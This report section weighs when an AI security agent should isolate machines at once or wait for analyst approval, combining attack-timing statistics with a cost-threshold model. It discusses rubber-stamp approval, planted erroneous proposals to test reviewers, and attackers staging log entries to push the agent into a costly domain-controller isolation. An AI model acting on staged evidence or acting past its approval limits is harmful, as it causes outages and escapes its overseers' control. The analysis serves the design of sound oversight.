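The main argument against requiring human approval for every action is that it limits the agent to the analyst's pace. An analyst who needs six minutes per request can approve only ten actions an hour, however quickly the agent reasons. The agent may still save the analyst the work of gathering evidence, but it loses its speed advantage when an attack is spreading. Routine requests also use up attention that the analyst needs for more consequential ones, such as those affecting the payroll server.

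The argument for human approval is that someone has to answer for an outage. In Thurner and colleagues' study, a security chief asked whether the analyst, the managers or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake, and said that customers want accountability. Logging an approver's name provides little accountability if that person could not realistically have refused. Approvers need to know what depends on the affected server, have time to check, and be able to refuse without risking blame for every attack that follows. A junior analyst with 30 requests waiting is responsible for decisions they cannot properly review or refuse.

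People can also take responsibility for a rule instead of each action under it. One analyst in the interviews described a rule requiring at least two people to approve a playbook before its release. If the manufacturer's managers approve the table entry for isolating laptops for four hours, they answer for those isolations, and nobody has to wake up to approve each one. Under the joint guidance of May 2026, people also decide which actions need approval, rather than the agent. Actions such as isolating the payroll server can then go to an analyst who has time to consider them.

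The company still has to check that this analyst is actually evaluating each proposal. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since a careful analyst will also approve nearly everything from a good agent. The paper therefore suggests planting proposals that contain a serious error and blocking them before they take effect. The manufacturer could occasionally send the night shift a request to isolate the wrong server. If analysts keep approving such requests, the agent is in practice acting without review, and the company should cut the agent's permissions to what it would trust the agent to do alone.

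## Speed against control: when waiting costs more than a wrong isolation

If an attacker is on the payroll server, they can keep working while an analyst reads the agent's request to isolate it. Whether the agent should wait for approval depends on how likely it is that the server is compromised, what the attacker could do in those minutes, and how much harm a wrong isolation would do.

### How fast attackers move

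Most published attack timings come from companies that sell detection and response, and are based on their own customers' incidents. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives breakout time, the time from an attacker's first access to their move to another system. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports ReliaQuest's timing of the same step. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) times data theft, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) times the first attempt on Active Directory, which runs on the domain controllers. Huntress (2026) reports a "time-to-ransom" for ransomware attacks. All five companies gain from alarming figures, because fast attacks are a good argument for buying a fast response.

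| From first access to | Time | Kind of figure | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another machine | 29 minutes | Average | CrowdStrike, criminal attacks in 2025 |
| Another machine | 27 seconds | Record | CrowdStrike, same cases |
| Another machine | 34 minutes | Average | ReliaQuest customers in 2025, from Infosecurity Magazine |
| Another machine | 4 minutes | Record | ReliaQuest, same source |
| Data theft | 72 minutes | Fastest quarter | Palo Alto Networks, over 750 incidents |
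| Attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours | Median | Sophos, 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Ransom | 20 hours | Average | Huntress, from 230,000 customer organisations |

Palo Alto Networks attributes the 72 minutes to "the fastest cases". KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), a copy of the company's announcement, specifies the fastest 25% of intrusions, so the other three-quarters took longer. The equivalent figure a year earlier was 285 minutes. The breakout averages describe only attacks that spread, because an attacker who never reaches a second machine has no breakout time. A company that applied the 29-minute average to every alert would overestimate the danger of waiting.

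Other figures suggest that attackers move more slowly once they are established. Huntress's time-to-ransom rose from 17 to 20 hours in 2025, and the company thinks attackers are spending longer avoiding detection and looking for valuable data. Sophos found that the median dwell time, the period before an attack is detected, was three days. These findings are compatible with a 29-minute breakout, since an attacker can reach a second machine in half an hour and then search the network for a day before encrypting anything. A ten-minute review may come too late to protect the second machine but still leave hours to protect the payroll records.

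*M-Trends 2026*, an annual report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a median of 22 seconds between one criminal group's first access and its hand-off to a second group, down from more than eight hours in 2022 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. This hand-off is not movement between machines, and it appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It is still a reason to treat a routine malware alert as urgent, as Kutscher recommends, because a more dangerous group may already have access.

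Some attacks do not spread from one machine to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data from cloud applications in under five minutes. Isolating a laptop would not have stopped the theft, and an access token could have kept working even after the account was disabled.

Attacks are common around the time of the manufacturer's 02:10 alert. Sophos established the local time of 321 attacks since January 2023, and 37.1% of them fell between 23:00 and 03:00. In its latest cases, attackers launched 88.1% of ransomware outside business hours. Waiting therefore tends to do the most harm when the fewest reviewers are on shift. Most of Sophos's cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, which may have nobody on shift at those hours.

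### How long the defence takes

Automated steps take seconds. In the tests described earlier, SENTINEL-RL took a median of 6.3 seconds to produce a written recommendation, the gate in the customer-service experiments took less than a millisecond, and the constrained-action system's full input filter took about 14 seconds. A SOC that used all three would wait about 20 seconds, roughly 1% of CrowdStrike's average breakout time. This total is rough because the times come from different systems.

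Roy and Singh report a much shorter time for AgentSOC, which completed its whole cycle in 506 milliseconds on an ordinary workstation. But they used GPT-4 only to propose possible attacks for comparison. An agent that queries several live systems and calls a large model after each query will take longer.

Human review accounts for most of the delay. A six-minute review takes up about a fifth of the 29-minute average breakout time. In the earlier example of 30 simultaneous requests, the average wait was 87 minutes, three times as long as the average breakout. Adding a second analyst would cut that wait by about 45 minutes, while removing the input filter would save 14 seconds.

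In Sophos's cases, data typically left the network about 79 hours after the attack began and just under two hours before anyone detected it. Faster approval would not have stopped the data from leaving, though it might have prevented encryption afterwards. A SOC that detects attacks this late would gain more from better telemetry than from an agent allowed to act without approval.

ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* puts average containment time at four minutes with AI agents and 16 hours with manual response. The manual figure looks unreliable. Another copy of the announcement gives it as "up to 16 hours on average", which is hard to interpret. A year earlier, ReliaQuest put containment at 6.3 hours without automation and as little as three minutes with it. If both manual figures are right, containment without automation took about two and a half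 times as long as it had a year earlier.

Customers who automate may also have better tools and more staff, and they may automate only the easy cases. Even a fair comparison of containment times would leave out the healthy machines that a faster system isolates by mistake.

### What automatic attack disruption has achieved

Microsoft reported in 2023, based on its internal data, that automatic attack disruption had saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption attempts. It also counted more than 6,500 devices spared since August of that year.

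In one case, attackers used remote desktop to reach a medical research laboratory's database server and began extracting credentials, the first step towards reaching 55 other devices. Defender shut them out of all the laboratory's devices before any analyst acted. Waiting would have done serious harm if the attackers had reached even a few of those 55 devices while a request waited in a queue.

The 91% figure covers devices that attackers tried to encrypt, so it doesn't measure how many innocent users or healthy machines Defender contained by mistake. Microsoft's later figure of 99% precision for automatic isolation reflects those mistakes, but it applies to a newer feature and leaves out attacks on which Defender never acted. A system can achieve high precision by acting only in the clearest cases and leaving the doubtful ones to analysts. In its 2023 announcement, Microsoft also promises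 "machine speed" without giving a response time.

### How sure the agent should be

Suppose the agent can either isolate a machine now or wait for a reviewer who always decides correctly. Let p be the probability that the machine is compromised, L the extra loss from waiting, and C the loss from a false isolation.

| | Machine compromised | Machine healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate now | 0 | C |
| Wait for the reviewer | L | 0 |

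The table leaves out any damage from before the request, because neither choice can change it. The expected costs are:

isolate now = (1 − p) × C

wait = p × L

Isolating now is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

The following figures are illustrative. If a false isolation of a laptop costs $500 and waiting for a reviewer lets an attacker do another $20,000 of damage, immediate isolation has the lower expected cost when the probability of infection is above 500 / 20,500, or 2.4%. At that probability, the agent isolates 40 healthy laptops for each infected one. Those 40 mistakes cost $20,000, the same as the added damage from waiting to isolate one infected laptop.

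For a domain controller, suppose C is $400,000 and L is $600,000, which makes the threshold 40%. Waiting costs far more than it does for the laptop, but the cost of a wrong isolation grows by a larger factor, so the agent needs much stronger evidence.

L is the damage the attacker can add during the review, not the total cost of the attack. If an attack could eventually cost $5 million but would add at most $20,000 of damage during the review, L is $20,000. Using $5 million would put the laptop's threshold at about one in 10,000, and the agent would isolate laptops on almost no evidence.

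By the same rule, requiring 99% certainty makes sense only if a wrong isolation does 99 times as much harm as waiting. That threshold would be too cautious for the manufacturer's ordinary laptops, but it may suit Microsoft, which sells one product to many companies and can't know which workstation runs a furnace.

### What changes the threshold

A faster reviewer reduces L. Suppose an attacker on the laptop is equally likely to spread in any minute and takes 29 minutes on average. The chance that they spread during a wait of t minutes is:

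1 − e^(−t/29)

If spreading causes about $107,000 of damage, a six-minute wait gives the $20,000 loss used above. Other waits give different thresholds:

| Wait for the reviewer | Chance that the attacker spreads first | L | Laptop threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.4% | $3,600 | 12.1% |
| 6 minutes | 18.7% | $20,000 | 2.4% |
| 87 minutes | 95.0% | $102,000 | 0.5% |

The agent should be about five times as sure before acting alone when a reviewer answers in one minute as when the reviewer takes six. If 30 requests arrive at once, the wait grows, and the agent should act on much weaker evidence. A fixed confidence threshold can't be right in both situations, so the gate should account for queue length. Real attackers pause and then act in bursts, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern that a longer wait justifies acting on weaker evidence.

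The calculation holds C at $500, which assumes that a wrongly isolated laptop stays offline for the same time however quickly the reviewer works. A fast reviewer may also release it sooner. If C and L fall by the same proportion, the threshold stays the same, but both kinds of mistake cost less.

Automatic expiry reduces C, the cost of a wrong isolation. If the $500 figure assumes a six-hour outage, a four-hour expiry lowers C to about $333 and the threshold for isolating to 1.6%. The rule leaves out the loss if the isolation expires and an infected laptop reconnects unchecked.

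Partial containment is a third option. In the earlier scoring, it removed 600 of the 750 points for isolating a domain controller, so it might cut C by the same proportion, from $400,000 to $80,000. Suppose an attacker still on the controller could do $200,000 of damage before the reviewer answered.

| Action on the domain controller | Loss if compromised | Loss if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | $0 | $400,000 |
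| Partial containment | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Wait | $600,000 | $0 |

With these figures, waiting is the best choice below about 17%, partial containment between 17% and 62%, and full isolation above 62%. Without the partial option, full isolation would be the best choice from 40%. Adding partial containment therefore lets the agent respond earlier and means it needs stronger evidence for full isolation.

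### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Reviewers refuse some correct requests and approve some wrong ones. Let m be the chance that the reviewer refuses to isolate a compromised machine, M the further loss if they do, and f the chance that they approve isolation of a healthy one. Waiting then costs:

p × (L + mM) + (1 − p) × fC

Comparing this with the cost of isolating now gives a new threshold:

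p > (1 − f)C / ((1 − f)C + L + mM)

Both kinds of error lower the threshold because they reduce the benefit of waiting for a reviewer. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers using the best approval screen approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and refused 14.2% of safe ones. If analysts did the same, and a wrongly refused isolation cost a further $80,000 for the laptop or $1 million for the controller, the threshold would fall from 2.4% to 1.2% for the laptop and from 40% to 29% for the controller.

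This assumes that nobody reviews an isolation after it happens. If the same analyst reviews the case whether the agent isolates first or waits, they may release an infected laptop or leave a healthy one offline either way. Those errors then affect both options, so the original threshold is roughly right again. Poor reviewers are therefore a weaker argument for letting an agent act first than the formula implies.

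### If the probability is wrong

The rule works only if p matches how often machines turn out to be compromised. An agent that reports 60% confidence may be right only 30% of the time. For the laptop this hardly matters, since both numbers are far above 2.4%. For the domain controller, the agent would isolate at 60%, but if the true probability is 30%, the expected cost is $280,000 for isolating and $180,000 for waiting.

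A score can easily be too high, because most signals come to nothing. CrowdStrike's threat hunters handle 14 million detection leads a day but send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads. This isn't a false-alarm rate, since many leads belong to the same event and software filters most of them, but it does mean that a suspicious record alone is very weak evidence. A score based on older alerts may also treat new kinds of ordinary activity as attacks, since CrowdStrike reports that AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate that people do.

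A company sees enough laptop alerts to check an agent's confidence on laptops. It may see only ten serious alerts a year on its domain controllers, where the decision depends most on such a check. If four of the ten prove to be real, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74% (the 95% interval), which is too wide a range to tell whether the agent's scores fall on the right side of a 40% threshold.

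### If one machine's loss depends on another's

The rule applies to one machine at a time. Suppose a faulty detection rule flags 100 laptops, each with an estimated 3% chance of being infected. Each is above the 2.4% threshold, so the agent would isolate all 100. But if the laptops include the whole dispatch office, no colleague can cover the work, and the average cost per laptop might rise from $500 to $2,000. That would raise the threshold for the group to 9.1%, so the agent should wait.

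Similarly, C for the second domain controller jumps once the first is offline, so the gate would have to recalculate C after each action.

L can fall in the same way. Isolating a laptop prevents little loss if the attacker already controls another machine with the same access. An agent that counts the full $20,000 for every infected laptop will overstate the benefit of the later isolations, unless the malware on each laptop could do separate damage.

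### If the attacker chooses the probability

An attacker who can write to the logs can raise p for any machine they choose. In the laboratory test by Enriquez described earlier, staged activity led an automated defence to lock out the domain administrator. Raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 95% gives limited protection, because the attacker can add more false evidence until the score passes the new threshold.

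Suppose the agent estimates a 95% chance that a domain controller is compromised, and that this estimate is accurate except when an attacker has staged the evidence against a healthy controller. Staged alerts would have to make up more than 58% of such cases before waiting was better than full isolation. If partial containment is also available, full isolation stops being the best option when staged alerts reach about 35% of cases. If staged alerts were rare and stayed rare, the rule would favour isolating the controller.

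Wrong isolations may not stay rare, because an attacker can decide how often to stage them. Once attackers know that a 95% score takes a controller offline, they can cause a $400,000 outage with a few false log entries and try again the next night. The company can't predict this from its past alerts, because attackers change their behaviour when the policy changes.

This is the main argument for fixed caps that no confidence score can override, such as the "never" rule for isolating a domain controller and the rule that one working controller must remain. A cap limits what an attacker can gain by deceiving the agent, however convincing the deception. But if the controller is compromised with 95% probability, partial containment has an expected cost of $194,000, compared with $20,000 for full isolation. The manufacturer accepts the extra $174,000 in expected cost in each such case to limit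 the harm a staged compromise can cause.

Below the caps, the agent can use the probability rule to decide whether to isolate an ordinary laptop now or join the queue. The hourly budget then limits the damage if the probabilities behind those decisions are wrong at the same time.

### Research on the trade-off

Weighing a response against its cost long predates language-model agents. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002) separated the damage an intrusion causes from the cost of responding to it and the cost of running the detector. Their model calls for no response if responding would cost more than the damage. It also includes a penalty, corresponding to C, for acting against legitimate activity.

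Under the simple rule, the agent either acts or waits for a person. In practice, the agent could also look for more evidence first. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, in which a decision-maker at each step either acts or accepts the delay of one more observation.

For example, if the domain controller has exactly a 40% chance of being compromised, isolating it and waiting each have an expected cost of $240,000. Suppose a 20-second query to another log could settle whether it is compromised. If the $600,000 loss builds up evenly over a six-minute review, waiting for the query has an expected cost of about $13,000. The agent should run the query first, provided the attacker can't alter that log too.

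Hammar and Stadler (2022) apply this approach to network defence in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*. They show that, in their model, the defender does best to take the next defensive step once its estimated probability that an intrusion is under way reaches a threshold. They trained defenders in a simulation and evaluated them on an emulated network. Their result supports using a threshold, but its level still depends on the costs someone enters into the model.

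Simulated competitions for autonomous defenders have the same dependence. In CAGE Challenge 2, a public contest from 2022, a defender lost one point each time it restored a machine and ten points for each step in which the attacker disrupted the main operational server. If waiting one step would allow that disruption, the rule gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. But the penalty for restoring a machine was the same for every machine, so a defender could score well without learning that taking a payroll server offline does more harm than taking a laptop offline. A high score is therefore poor evidence that it would be safe at the manufacturer.

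Roy and Singh's scoring formula includes business impact but not the probability of an attack. In the demonstration, the language model gave the leading explanation, misuse of stolen credentials, a confidence of 0.74. Isolating the workstation would have scored the same if that confidence had been 0.10. Under the decision rule, that drop would reverse the decision for a domain controller, but not for a laptop whose isolation causes little disruption. AgentSOC's other checks may remove some unlikely explanations before scoring, but the score doesn't distinguish a probable attack from a merely possible one.

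No published field study appears to compare approval regimes on both attack losses and false isolations. The incident reports record how long attackers take, and Microsoft counts devices saved. Hossain and colleagues measured approval decisions, but their subjects were volunteers in an experiment. Nie and colleagues say that research on security agents often uses assessment methods that can't be compared, so combining smaller studies would not easily fill the gap. Companies therefore have to estimate C and L themselves.

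The manufacturer could start by noting from its own records, for each isolation request, when the agent asked, when a person answered, whether the machine proved to be compromised, what the attacker did before the answer, and how long any healthy machine stayed offline. Simply comparing fast and slow approvals would understate the value of speed, because analysts answer the most alarming requests first, and those attacks probably do more damage however quickly someone responds. To avoid this, the company could choose at random, for ordinary laptops only, whether the agent isolates the machine immediately or waits for approval.
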